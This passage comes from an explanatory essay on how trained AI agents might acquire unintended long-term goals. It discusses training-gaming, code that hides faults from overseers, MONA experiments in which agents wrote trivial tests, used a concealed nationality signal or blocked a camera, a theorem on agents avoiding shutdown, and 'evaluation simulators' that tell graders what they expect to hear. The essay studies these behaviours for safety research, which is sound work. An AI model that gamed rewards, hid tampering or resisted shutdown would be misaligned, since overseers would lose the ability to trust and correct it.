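The remedy did not work well in their simulated news service, where showing an article increased readers' interest in its topic and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the system predict clicks more accurately, but it also changed the readers faster. Among systems with more than 60% accuracy, those trained this way changed readers more than equally accurate systems trained the ordinary way. The researchers designed the simulation so that readers would change somewhat under any training method. The experiment therefore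 shows that a different training method can increase the change, but it doesn't measure how much real news services change their readers.

Whether training rewards the business agent for long-term investment depends on what carries over from one task to the next. If every simulated firm starts afresh, an investment that pays off on day 40 earns no reward. But the developers might run a sequence of tasks on the same firm, to accustom the agent to a long history, and discard versions of the agent with poor recent scores. Training could then favour investing for next month, even though every episode officially ends on day 30. Carlsmith cautions that this kind of selection may be much weaker than direct adjustment of the weights, and recommends inspecting the training process and running experiments.

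### Goals that training does not punish

A system can acquire a beyond-episode goal even if nothing carries over from one episode to the next. Carlsmith imagines training a model to collect as many gold coins as possible in ten minutes. The model could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time, if pursuing that goal also works well in ten-minute episodes. He compares this with evolution, which has run for only a few billion years and so cannot have selected creatures for their effects in a trillion years, though some people care about what happens then.

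Carlsmith's basic argument against expecting beyond-episode goals is that training doesn't directly push models towards them. A model could ignore everything after the episode and receive the same reward. If a beyond-episode goal ever leads the model to give up reward within the episode, training punishes it. But training doesn't punish a model that deliberately earns high reward now in order to pursue its goal later, because that model gives up no reward. This is a form of what Carlsmith calls *training-gaming*.

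How strongly training punishes a long-term goal depends on how often the goal makes the model lose reward. Suppose option A earns the business agent 10 within the 30-day episode, while option B earns 8 within it and 100 the year after. An agent that aims to maximise the total picks B and loses 2 units of reward. If one episode in 1,000 contains such a choice, the average loss is 0.002 per episode, or 0.02% of the reward when a typical episode earns 10. Carlsmith uses "slack" for the room that training leaves for goals that perform slightly worse than the best.

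We can't predict exactly how training would respond from the average alone. Alibaba's method compares 16 attempts at the same task. If the agent chooses A in some attempts and B in others, the attempts with A score 2 points higher and training makes A more likely, which could be a strong correction on this one task. But if the agent chooses B in all 16, there is no higher-scoring attempt to reinforce, and the agent keeps choosing B. Even a successful correction might teach the agent only to choose A in similar cases, without removing its general concern for later years.

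Some long-term goals never reduce an agent's reward in training. Suppose an agent trained on 30-day episodes considers later years only to break ties. It picks whichever option earns more reward within the 30 days. If two options both earn 10, it picks the one that leaves the firm better off next year. Its reward is always as high as that of an agent that cares about nothing after the episode, so training never removes the goal for scoring badly.

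The agent's concern for the future can be somewhat stronger than a tie-breaker and still cost nothing here. If it values each unit of later reward at *w* units now, it prefers B only when

8 + 100*w* > 10,

which means that *w* must be above 0.02. With any smaller weight it picks A every time. All these goals are training-compatible, meaning that they produce optimal behaviour in training, and the reward alone cannot tell a developer which one the agent has.

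A tie-breaker can matter a great deal after deployment. Many of a real firm's decisions, such as whether to sign a ten-year lease that starts next spring, have no effect within 30 days. The options therefore tie on 30-day profit, so the agent's concern for later years would determine its choice.

### Why longer episodes might still matter

The basic argument applies to episodes of any length. Training on month-long episodes puts no more direct pressure on a model to care about the year five trillion than training on five-minute ones. Carlsmith still thinks longer episodes make beyond-episode goals somewhat more likely, though he presents this as an intuition.

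Carlsmith's most concrete reason is that pursuing a long-term goal effectively may require more than applying a general planning ability to a later date. The model may also need habits of attention, beliefs about distant consequences and rules of thumb for dealing with them, and longer episodes would develop more of these. He finds this plausible, but considers it "especially speculative" that longer episodes would also lead a model to think more about what happens after they end, which would give it more things to form goals about.

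He also has a "very hazy" intuition that a model trained to care about the next month or year is more likely to start caring about the indefinite future than one trained to care about the next five minutes. He does not know how to justify it. Appealing to simplicity does not obviously help, because he is not sure that "five minutes" is a simpler concept than "a month".

The first reason is the strongest, but it mainly explains how a model would become able to pursue a long-term goal, more than why it would adopt one. Christiano's list of ways to extend planning from 100 days to 10,000 had the same gap. A business agent with accurate beliefs about the firm's tenth year might use them only when its owner asked about that year.

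Longer episodes can also be dangerous when the model has no goals beyond the episode. A model that cares only about its reward within a month-long episode has a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would succeed within the month. A model with a five-minute episode has far fewer such opportunities.

### Correcting faults discovered late

Developers might also lengthen the incentivised episode without intending to. Christiano described how this could happen in *Mechanism 1*, one of his comments on Barak and Edelman's essay. A firm that wants an AI system to write good code can judge the code without running it, by reading it and asking the system to explain its decisions. It can also run the code and see what users say in the first hour. Running the code is often very informative, so Christiano fears that competition will push firms to do it. But this also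 rewards code that hides faults or fakes user reports, since such code looks just as good as sound code for the first hour.

The firm may discover some of this tampering months later and could then train the system on those cases as examples of what not to do. The tampering the firm knows about would stop, but the system might have learned either not to tamper at all or only to avoid tampering that the firm would catch later. In the second case, it has acquired a longer-term goal even though the firm only wanted a short task done. Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model fits its training data too closely, because the system has learned to avoid only the bad behavior that the firm eventually notices.

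If the firm trains on faults it found six months after the action, what Carlsmith calls the "incentivised episode" grows to six months, however the training code defines an episode. The system's new concern may then fall within the incentivised episode, even though that concern extends far beyond the episode the firm had in mind.

Christiano adds that selection could have this effect even if the firm never trained on the bad cases. In his example, 5% of systems have long-term goals, while the other 95% have short-term goals and consistently take opportunities to tamper. If an audit of 1,000 such systems exposed 90% of the short-term ones and the firm discarded those, 95 short-term systems would remain alongside the 50 long-term ones, and the long-term share would rise from 5% to about 34%. A second audit of the same kind would raise it to about 84%. The share would rise more slowly if the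 audits also exposed some of the long-term systems.

Christiano's "wild" guess was a 40% chance that measurement tampering would become a significant problem if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time. His deeper worry was that each correction removes only the faults people can still find and fix, so the failures left at the end would be ones nobody can reverse.

Edelman objected that this story requires companies to ignore the concern that Christiano raises. Companies might ignore it because everything seems to be going well, but then the AI systems would have to hide their tampering almost perfectly, which sounds very difficult even for a superhuman system. Or companies might understand the danger and continue because of competition. He argued that this also requires tampering so well hidden that leaders do not expect it to hurt their own profits. He also asked why serious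 problems would appear only after AI systems had taken control, unless the systems were cooperating.

Another commenter compared the situation to climate change, where decades of evidence have not produced an adequate response. Edelman replied that nearly all the harm from polluters' emissions falls on others, whereas a misaligned AI system would harm the firm that has it, much as a dishonest employee or shoddy accounts would, so the firm would have a reason to act. He acknowledged much uncertainty about who would be harmed.

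One commenter in the thread agreed that tampering would almost certainly do firms some harm, but argued that a firm can quickly train away any problem common enough to affect its profits and would be under strong pressure to do so. If that is right, Edelman's point about self-interest partly supports Christiano's mechanism, which begins when a firm notices a problem and corrects it. Edelman's objection is stronger against the catastrophic ending. A firm that keeps finding new tampering after each correction has reason to suspect that its corrections are teaching the AI to hide tampering, and it could change its method before the failures become irreversible.

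### Rewarding what a judge expects to pay off

Some developers will want their AI systems to have long-term goals. A business owner might want an AI agent to care about profit over the next year, but training it on many year-long episodes would take too long. Carlsmith describes an alternative in which a judge looks at the agent's short-term behaviour and rewards whatever seems likely to produce the desired long-term result.

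The reward in this scheme depends on what the judge expects to happen over the following year, not on what actually happens. The developers therefore train the agent on predicted outcomes and hope that it will care about actual ones. Carlsmith writes that one can view this as intentionally creating a form of goal misgeneralisation. Current safety training is somewhat similar. Carlsmith notes that developers who use short conversations to train a model to be harmless want it to refuse to help build a bomb even if nobody will set the bomb off for a decade.

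One reason the judge's errors matter is that an agent can earn reward by exploiting them. If the judge always gives high marks to plans with detailed sales forecasts, even invented ones, an agent that aims at high marks will invent forecasts and outscore one that aims at profit. If the judge is accurate and hard to manipulate, the agent that aims at profit could do as well or better. Carlsmith compares that agent to an employee who works for the company's long-term profit and wastes no time thinking about the supervisor.

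The second reason is that a judge may be unable to tell several long-term goals apart. In Carlsmith's example, a model's behaviour seems likely to make a company successful in three years, but the judge cannot tell whether it will also do great harm to outsiders. A reward based on the actual results three years later could reflect that harm. Similarly, two business agents might both propose opening a second shop, one to make a profit and the other to control as much property as possible. If the judge gives both proposals the same mark, training does not favour either goal over the other. The length of the episode does not limit how far into the future either goal extends, because the agent is learning from predictions about later years.

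An AI system can do long-term work without having a long-term goal. Carlsmith imagines someone who cannot work out how to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but can recognise good next steps. A system that cares only about this person's immediate approval might do best by proposing steps that lead to the billion dollars. This depends on how well the person can evaluate the steps. If the system can persuade the person to approve plans that will not work, it will propose those plans.

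### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". They wanted to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns high reward through an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it adjusts each action according to the discounted total of current and later rewards. MONA uses only the current reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later:

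MONA objective at step i = rᵢ + approvalᵢ

An overseer who understood the value of option B could therefore approve it, and the agent would learn to choose it. But the agent would gain nothing by arranging for easier rewards later. Co-author David Lindner explained on the AI safety research podcast AXRP (2025) that the method cuts the connection between future rewards and the current action. If the overseer does not understand how an early action sets up a later trick, the action earns no extra approval.

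One of the team's experiments closely resembles Barak and Edelman's example of an AI software developer that writes tests for its own later work. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The code's score depended on the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. Farquhar and colleagues trained agents with both methods, using identical rewards and ten random seeds for each. They told the model to act as a bad programmer because it was already too good at such problems to show much improvement.

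After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. On a list-sorting problem, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent wrote code that sorted the list. The ordinary agent earned more reward in training but did much worse on tests the researchers had kept back.

In the second experiment, an agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most

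0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4.

The ordinary agent scored higher than that, although a monitoring model found almost no references to nationality. The agent had learned to describe the same finances more negatively for English applicants than for Welsh ones, and its decisions got much worse when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

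The monitor's penalty may not have taught the ordinary agent to conceal what it was doing, although that would fit Christiano's fear. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the agent for mentioning nationality, yet it still used the hidden signal. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

The third experiment used a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, minus 0.01 per step, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. The designers wanted one box in the hole, but an agent that first blocked the camera could push in both. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps of future reward counted in training, and the agent became more likely to block the camera as that number grew. When they trained a neural network on the task, it learned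 to block the camera under ordinary training and to push in a single box under MONA. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a follow-up that reproduced the team's public code, confirmed this difference.

This is good evidence that the span over which training assigns credit affects which strategies an agent learns, even when the task and rewards stay the same. But the language-model tasks had only two steps, and the longer task was a toy problem with at most 50 steps. None of the experiments tested what an agent would pursue years after its training.

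MONA also depends on how the overseer forms the approval. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried basing it on results. A fixed copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and the reward for that decision became the approval. The agent quickly learned to influence the copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected the decisions again. The approval has to reflect whether a plan *seems* good to the overseer in advance. MONA becomes more like ordinary reinforcement learning as the approval depends more on the plan's results.

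That restriction can keep an agent from learning good strategies. In 2016, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in a game that included a move experts at first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved that move in advance, so an agent trained with MONA would probably never have learned it. A business agent would likewise miss any profitable strategy whose value its overseer could not see. Partly for this reason, Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, whose faults they think developers can still usually detect and correct.

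MONA does not prevent tricks that work in one step, such as persuading the judge with an invented forecast. It also removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates. Farquhar and colleagues note that a model might pursue undesired strategies for other reasons, such as a character that its developers gave it. A business agent that already cared about the firm's tenth year could keep that goal throughout MONA training, as long as the judge still approved each of its actions.

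## Why training behaviour is compatible with many goals

A developer who has watched the business agent complete thousands of 30-day tasks still has to guess what it will do in its second year. Philosophers call reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones induction. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued that nobody can prove that induction won't lead us to false conclusions. Nelson Goodman later added a problem that bears more directly on AI training. Even if we could be sure that past patterns will continue, we would still have to decide which patterns those are.

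### A goal with a date in it

Goodman invented the word "grue" to make the point. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, a thing is grue if it is green and examined before some future time *t*, or blue and not examined before *t*. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue, so the same records support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the two claims conflict about any emerald first examined after *t*, which would be green under the first claim and blue under the second.

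A goal can change at a date that training never reaches. Suppose a business agent is trained in simulated firms whose calendars all stop before 1 January 2030. It might have learned to seek profit, or to seek profit until that date and as much floor space as possible from then on. As long as it doesn't prepare for the change in advance, it behaves identically and earns the same reward in every training episode under either goal.

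Goodman argued that whether mentioning a date makes the second goal more complicated depends on the language. Let "bleen" mean blue if examined before *t* and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define "green" as grue before *t* and bleen afterwards. To that person, the ordinary claim about emeralds is the one with an odd date in it. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) illustrates this with the same 2030 date.

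Goodman's own solution was that we prefer "green" because it is better *entrenched*, meaning that people have used it in many more past predictions. Philosophers have not agreed on this or any other solution, and new proposals still appear, such as *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025). Entrenchment is of little help to the developers, because the fact that they have always described the agent as seeking "profit" is no evidence about which quantity its network tracks.

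The language argument is weaker for a neural network than for a philosopher, because a network's design already makes some calculations easier than others. A network probably needs less machinery if its calculations don't use the date. Such a preference among solutions that fit the data equally well is an *inductive bias*, and it may well rule out the floor-space goal. But many alternative goals to profit, such as a growing bank balance or a grader's approval, don't involve a date either, so a bias against using the date wouldn't rule them out.

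### What the no-free-lunch theorem proves

Computer scientists have a mathematical relative of Goodman's riddle, which they call the no-free-lunch theorem. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, introduce it with a bowl of oatmeal that may or may not be tasty on each of three mornings. There are eight possible sequences of mornings. A prediction rule looks at the earlier mornings and predicts the next one, and there are 128 such rules, including some very silly ones. Every rule is right all three times in exactly one of the eight sequences and wrong all three times in exactly one other. It makes one mistake in three sequences and two mistakes in the remaining three. Its average error is therefore

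(0 + 1 + 3 × ⅓ + 3 × ⅔) / 8 = ½.

No rule beats a coin toss on average, whether it expects the past to continue or expects the opposite.

Their second example also applies to the business agent. Suppose an observer sorts the agent's decisions by three yes-or-no features, which gives eight kinds of situation, and has seen what the agent does in six of them. The agent has two options in each situation, so it could act in four different ways across the other two. Whatever the agent did in the first six, any forecast for the remaining two is completely right in one of the four cases, half right in two and completely wrong in one.

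Under the general theorem, every learning algorithm has the same expected error on cases outside its training data, averaged over all possible problems with equal weight on each. Scientists often choose between methods by testing them on data they have held back and keeping the best. David Wolpert, who proved the early versions of the theorem, points out in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that keeping the worst would work equally well on this average.

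The no-free-lunch theorem does not imply that all learning algorithms do equally well in the actual world, and nobody behaves as if they do. The result depends largely on giving every possible problem equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, point out that this amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible, since after any number of examples the next case is still fifty-fifty. Real data are very different. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of real datasets far below their original size, which would be almost impossible if the labels were random. They also found that language models favour simple number sequences even before any training. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) proves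 that some algorithms do better than others once simpler problems get more weight.

Wolpert accepts that problems may not all carry equal weight in the real world, and writes that he does not intend the theorems to advocate equal weighting. An algorithm's performance depends on how well it matches the problems it meets. But he insists that pointing out unequal weights doesn't show that they favour one's own algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that anyone who claims that all algorithms are equivalent has to justify the equal weighting, and that Wolpert has not done so.

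They agree on a weaker claim, that for any algorithm that uses only data, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. This is enough to show that a forecast of the business agent's long-term goal must rest on something besides its training record. The theorem gives no reason to think that the agent probably has a strange goal. Even a fifty-fifty estimate relies on an assumption about how to weight the possibilities.

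### The training-compatible goal set

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), two DeepMind researchers, turned the idea of many goals that fit the same training into a formal object in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They treat a goal as a list θ that gives every state of the world a reward. They divide the states into those the agent visited in training and those it did not. The *training-compatible goal set* is then

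G = {θ : in every state visited in training, the trained agent's action has the highest expected reward under θ}.

The goal that the developers rewarded may be only one of the goals compatible with the system's behaviour in training. In a video game with a coin at the end of the level, for example, the behaviour is compatible with both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end.

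Krakovna and Kramar considered an agent in an unfamiliar state where it can either accept being shut down or carry on. They proved that, under certain assumptions, most goals in this set would lead the agent to carry on.

The proof works by swapping rewards. Suppose that one compatible goal gives shutdown a reward of 10 and another new state, such as owning a warehouse, a reward of 4. The agent can collect the shutdown reward only once, but it can return to the warehouse state repeatedly, and suppose that after discounting these visits are worth twice the reward for a single visit. Avoiding shutdown is worth 4 × 2 = 8, so the agent accepts shutdown. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 4 and avoiding it is worth 10 × 2 = 20, so the agent refuses. Neither state occurred in training, so the altered goal fits the training behaviour as well as the original did.

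If there are *n* such states to swap with, every goal that leads the agent to accept shutdown has *n* different counterparts that lead it to avoid shutdown. At least n/(n+1) of the goals therefore lead it to avoid shutdown, which is 90% when *n* is 9. A state counts only if its discounted visits add up to more than one. If the agent first reaches a state on the thirtieth step and can then stay there, the discounted visits add up to about 0.47 with a discount factor of 0.9, so the state does not count. With a discount factor of 0.99, they add up to about 75, so it does. Agents that look further ahead therefore have more states to swap with, and a larger share of their possible goals lead them to avoid shutdown.

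The result depends on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list. The agent must learn a goal, and every goal in the set must be equally likely to be the one it learns. The numbers of states and actions must be finite. No reward may be negative, because an agent that kept receiving negative rewards could do better by shutting down. The discount factor must be high enough for at least one state to count. The agent must also be unable to return from the new state to any state it visited in training. The swap also assumes that no action during training could have led to the new states, because a large enough reward there could have made a different training action best.

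The assumption that the goals are equally likely is the hardest to accept. It closely resembles the equal weighting in the no-free-lunch theorem, and the biases of training make some goals much more likely than others. The last listed assumption does not fit the business agent well either, since a firm in its second year will still have many days that resemble days in training. The 90% figure therefore does not estimate how often real agents would resist shutdown. The definition is still useful without the theorem, because it separates what the training behaviour establishes (that the goal is in the set) from any claim about which of those goals the agent has.

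### Predicting an agent whose goal is known

Even an observer who knows exactly what an agent wants can fail to predict what it will do, because its choices also depend on what it believes. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) of Google DeepMind worked out the limits of prediction in this case.

Bellot and colleagues describe the agent's beliefs with a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that state how each variable depends on other variables and on hidden factors. One can use such a model to calculate what would happen if someone forced a variable Z to take the value z, instead of letting it arise by itself. The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility Y, a number between 0 and 1, according to its own model. That model may differ from the true one. They don't claim that a network literally contains these equations,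 only that its behaviour fits them.

Their main assumption is that the agent is *grounded*, which means that it has correct beliefs about what follows from each decision in the environment where people have observed it. In symbols,

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V) for every decision d,

where V stands for all the observed variables, P_d for their true probabilities after decision d, and P̂_d for the probabilities in the agent's model. This is generous to the observer, who gets a competent agent, unlimited data and a known goal. The agent then moves to an environment where something forces Z to equal z.

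Bellot and colleagues call the agent *weakly predictable* there if the observer can rule out at least one decision for certain. To rule out a decision d*, the observer needs an alternative d that looks better in every internal model that fits the data. If the observer can rule out all decisions but one, the agent is *strongly predictable*. With only two decisions to choose from, weak and strong predictability are the same.

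Theorem 1 states exactly when an observer can rule out d*. Let c be whatever the agent can see before it decides. After decision d, suppose that c and z occur together in a share q_d of cases, with an average utility of m_d, and that Z takes some other value in a share u_d. The observer needs some alternative d for which

m_d · q_d / (q_d + u_d) − (m_d* · q_d* + u_d*) / (q_d* + u_d*) > 0.

The expression is easier to follow when the agent sees nothing beforehand. Then q_d is simply the share of cases with Z = z, so both denominators equal 1, which leaves

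m_d · q_d − (m_d* · q_d* + u_d*) > 0.

The first term is the worst the agent could expect from d. The agent knows the results in cases where Z was already z. In all other cases, nobody has seen what happens when something forces Z to change, so the worst possibility is a utility of 0. The bracket is the best the agent could expect from d*, with a utility of 1 in all the unseen cases. If the worst case for d still beats the best case for d*, no grounded agent will choose d*. If no alternative passes this test, some internal models fit all the data and favour d*.

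### The medical example

Bellot and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an AI that chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1. Success is Y = 1, and a patient's blood pressure Z is either 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, which differ in ways nobody observes. Some patients then start taking a second drug that fixes blood pressure at Z = 1. For each type, the table lists the result of treatment 0 first and the result of treatment 1 second, with 1 for success and 0 for failure.

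| Patient type | Natural blood pressure | Results without the drug | With the drug, first model | With the drug, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Success rate | | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

Both models predict the same results without the drug, so no amount of data from patients who don't take it can distinguish them. They differ only for types 2, 3 and 5, whose blood pressure is naturally 0. For patients on the drug, an AI with the first model expects success rates of 0.2 for treatment 0 and 0.8 for treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 1. An AI with the second model expects 0.8 for treatment 0 and 0.4 for treatment 1, so it chooses treatment 0.

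Treatment 1 succeeds more often overall. Among patients whose blood pressure is naturally high (1), it succeeds every time, while treatment 0 succeeds half the time. Most observers would therefore have bet on treatment 1. But patients with naturally high blood pressure may differ from the others in hidden ways, so their results may not apply to people whose blood pressure a drug has changed.

Theorem 1 leads to the same conclusion. The worst case for treatment 1 is a success rate of 0.4, and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The difference is −0.4, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 0. The worst case for treatment 0 is 0.2, and the best case for treatment 1 is 1. That difference is −0.8, so the observer cannot rule out treatment 1 either. The data still provide some information, because both differences would be −1 without them.

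How common would Z = 1 have to be for the observer to rule out treatment 0? The following calculation is the present author's own extension of the example. Keep the success rates among patients with Z = 1 at 0.5 and 1, and let p be the share of the data with Z = 1. The worst case for treatment 1 is p, and the best case for treatment 0 is 0.5p + 1 − p. The difference is

p − (0.5p + 1 − p) = 1.5p − 1,

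which is positive only if p is greater than two thirds. In Bellot and colleagues' data p is 0.4. At p = 0.8 the difference would be 0.2, and the observer could be certain that the AI would not choose treatment 0.

The same calculation works for other success rates. If the better option's success rate is higher by g among the observed cases with Z = 1, p must exceed 1/(1 + g). With an advantage of 0.1, about 91% of the data would need to have Z = 1. Even if one option always succeeded and the other always failed, more than half would need to. So we can be certain about a changed environment only if most of the old data already resembled it in the relevant respect.

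The business agent could face a similar change. Suppose that some simulated firms had bank loans, and that the simulator gave loans mainly to firms with loyal customers but hid customer loyalty from the agent. Expansion worked well for firms with loans. In the real world, the owner takes out a loan for an ordinary firm. The agent might believe that loans make expansion succeed, or that loyal customers do, and its training record would look the same either way. If a condition never occurred in training, such as a second year of trading, p is 0 and the record rules out nothing.

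### Weaker assumptions and wider limits

Bellot and colleagues also show that if the observer knows that something about a variable will change but not how, and the agent has been told no more than that, the data don't rule out any decision (Theorem 3). Some information about the new environment can help, but it may not settle which choice the AI will make. In one variant, the AI moves to older patients, 90% of whom have Z = 1, compared with 40% in the original data. The lower limits on its preference are then −0.55 for treatment 1 over treatment 0 and −1 for the reverse, so both choices remain possible.

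Small errors in the agent's beliefs also widen the range. When Bellot and colleagues allowed the agent's probabilities to differ from the true ones by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance, the original limits of −0.4 and −0.8 fell to −0.55 and −0.88. An agent that ignores small differences in utility is also harder to predict, because it reliably prefers an alternative only when that alternative is better by some margin.

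The limits so far assume that the observer knows the AI's goal. If the observer doesn't, uncertainty about goals adds to the uncertainty about beliefs. Suppose the medical AI has learned its own measure of health, which registers success in at least 90% of the cases where the official measure does. The limits then become −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, both limits are −1.

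Some questions about an agent's beliefs remain open no matter how much of its behaviour people record. Under one definition, a decision is fair to a person if the result would have been equally good had that person belonged to another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that no one can infer from an agent's behaviour that it believes its decisions are unfair in this sense, or even that it believes they are nearly fair. Its beliefs about how much harm it causes are easier to infer, but only to within a range.

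All these results concern what an observer can know for certain. They allow every internal model that fits the data, however contrived, much as Goodman's riddle allows "grue". An actual medical AI might be very likely to choose treatment 1 and would still count as unpredictable under Theorem 1. The theorem is a serious obstacle for anyone who has to guarantee that an agent will never take a certain action. If a reasonable bet is enough, the theorem mainly shows that the bet relies on assumptions about the agent's internal model.

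### When perfect feedback leaves two goals open

Greater capability may correct an AI's beliefs without resolving the ambiguity about its goal. An earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt shows that, under certain conditions, an agent that acts optimally through every change in its environment must have learned the true causal structure. The second medical AI could not stay wrong about the drug and also treat everyone optimally. But the theorem takes the agent's goal as given, as Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They prove that ambiguity about the goal can remain even when the agent understands the world perfectly.

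The paper's title refers to the problem of training an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about *latent* matters, which the people asking cannot observe. Developers can't base a reward directly on something they can't observe. In the main example, an AI examines pieces of code and reports whether they are correct, and a human engineer grades its answers. Developers later want to use the AI on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

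Friedl and colleagues call an answer *truthful* if it is correct and *honest* if it reports what the AI considers most likely. A football referee who relies on a mistaken linesman can be honest without being truthful. Friedl and colleagues show that truthfulness and honesty coincide for a sufficiently capable AI with enough information, so rewarding correct answers looks like a good way to train honesty.

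The difficulty is that two goals would earn full reward:

- **Report the truth.** The AI answers "correct" only if the code is correct.
- **Match the grader.** The AI answers "correct" only if the engineer would judge the code to be correct.

Suppose an engineer grades 1,000 pieces of code without error. An AI that aims to report the truth and an AI that aims to match the engineer's grades would give the same 1,000 answers. They would differ on another 50 pieces of code with faults that the engineer would miss. The first AI would flag all 50, and the second would approve them. Friedl and colleagues call the second kind of AI an *evaluation simulator*.

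The general proof follows the same steps. A training environment is ambiguous between two goals if they make the same behaviour optimal in every situation that training covers. An agent could then pursue the unintended goal everywhere with full competence and still behave optimally for the intended goal in training, so a training method that accepts any fully competent agent may produce it. If the two goals require very different actions somewhere outside training, the agent will competently do the wrong thing there. This is goal misgeneralisation, and the argument for it (their Lemma 1) covers far more than honesty. Theorem 5.2 applies the argument to a grader who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere.

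Mistakes during training make the problem worse if the AI can learn to predict them. Suppose the engineer wrongly approves 10 of the 1,000 pieces of code, all with the same kind of fault. An AI that reports the truth gets 990 marks, while one that matches the grader gets 1,000. Under Theorem 5.1, every fully capable agent is then an evaluation simulator. Random mistakes need not have this effect, because matching the grader is no easier than telling the truth when nobody can foresee the errors.

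Developers grading the business agent on a 30-day task cannot observe next year's profit. They can reward the agent for accurate reports about this month's accounts, and all their grades may be right. The agent could still have learned to tell the owner whatever a careful accountant would believe. The difference between doing that and telling the truth would matter once the agent made a forecast or signed a contract that the accountant could not evaluate.

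Theorem 5.2 is weaker than the word "impossibility" suggests. It shows that training cannot guarantee an honest agent if the method does not favour any of the agents that perform perfectly in training over the others. Actual training methods have inductive biases, which could favour honesty or the imitation of graders. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. If an advanced system had concepts that its developers lacked, it would be harder even to define an honest answer.

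### Ways to narrow the possibilities

One response is to make stronger assumptions. If nothing hidden affected both blood pressure and recovery, and the AI's model reflected this, fixing Z at 1 would produce the success rates already observed among patients with Z = 1. The AI would therefore choose treatment 1, however few such patients there had been. Bellot and colleagues show that even a partial assumption, that another measured variable accounts for the hidden connection, narrows the range of possible preferences.

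An observer might assume that training favours simple goals, or goals that the agent's instructions mention. The forecast is then only as good as the assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard this dependence as normal. They argue that we can justify many learning methods relative to the assumptions a user supplies, without proving that the world suits induction in general. That standard seems reasonable for the business agent too, provided the developers state their assumption and look for evidence against it.

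Developers can also observe the agent in more varied environments. Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 2 shows that observations from several environments, each with different variables held fixed, allow tighter predictions than observations from one. In the medical case, a trial of the second drug would settle the question. The developers of the business agent could run simulated firms with calendars set in the 2030s, or give loans to firms at random.

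Each such test rules out the goals that would have led to different behaviour in it. It cannot rule out a goal that would change behaviour only in situations still further away, and people have to think of a rival goal before they can design a test for it. Continuing to train the agent after deployment does not help in principle, because its next action always comes after the latest data. In practice, frequent retraining could keep the gap between the data and the next action small.

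The remaining option is to look inside the model. The two medical AIs behave identically until the drug arrives, but they compute different things, and a researcher who could read their internal models would know which treatment each would choose. Bellot and colleagues conclude that methods for designing and inferring such models deserve more work. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, to provide feedback during training. Their impossibility result covers only training strategies that depend on behaviour alone, so it would not directly apply to training that uses this feedback.

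Evidence from inside a network also needs checking. Researchers might train a probe, a small program that reads a network's internal activity, to detect whether the network represents a statement as true. They can only check the probe on statements whose truth people already know. A well-informed person would believe all the true ones and reject the false ones, so the probe may have learned to detect either truth or what such a person would believe.

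## What makes some generalisations likelier than others

The business agent's record is consistent with many goals, but the design of the network, the data, the program that adjusts the weights and the order of the training stages all make some of them likelier than others.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, measured how strong such preferences can be. They trained small networks on functions that turn seven yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, which gives 128 possible input combinations. They trained each network on 64 of these combinations until it made no mistakes, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the training half perfectly, and picking one of them at random would do no better than chance on the test half. The networks did much better than chance when the target function was simple.

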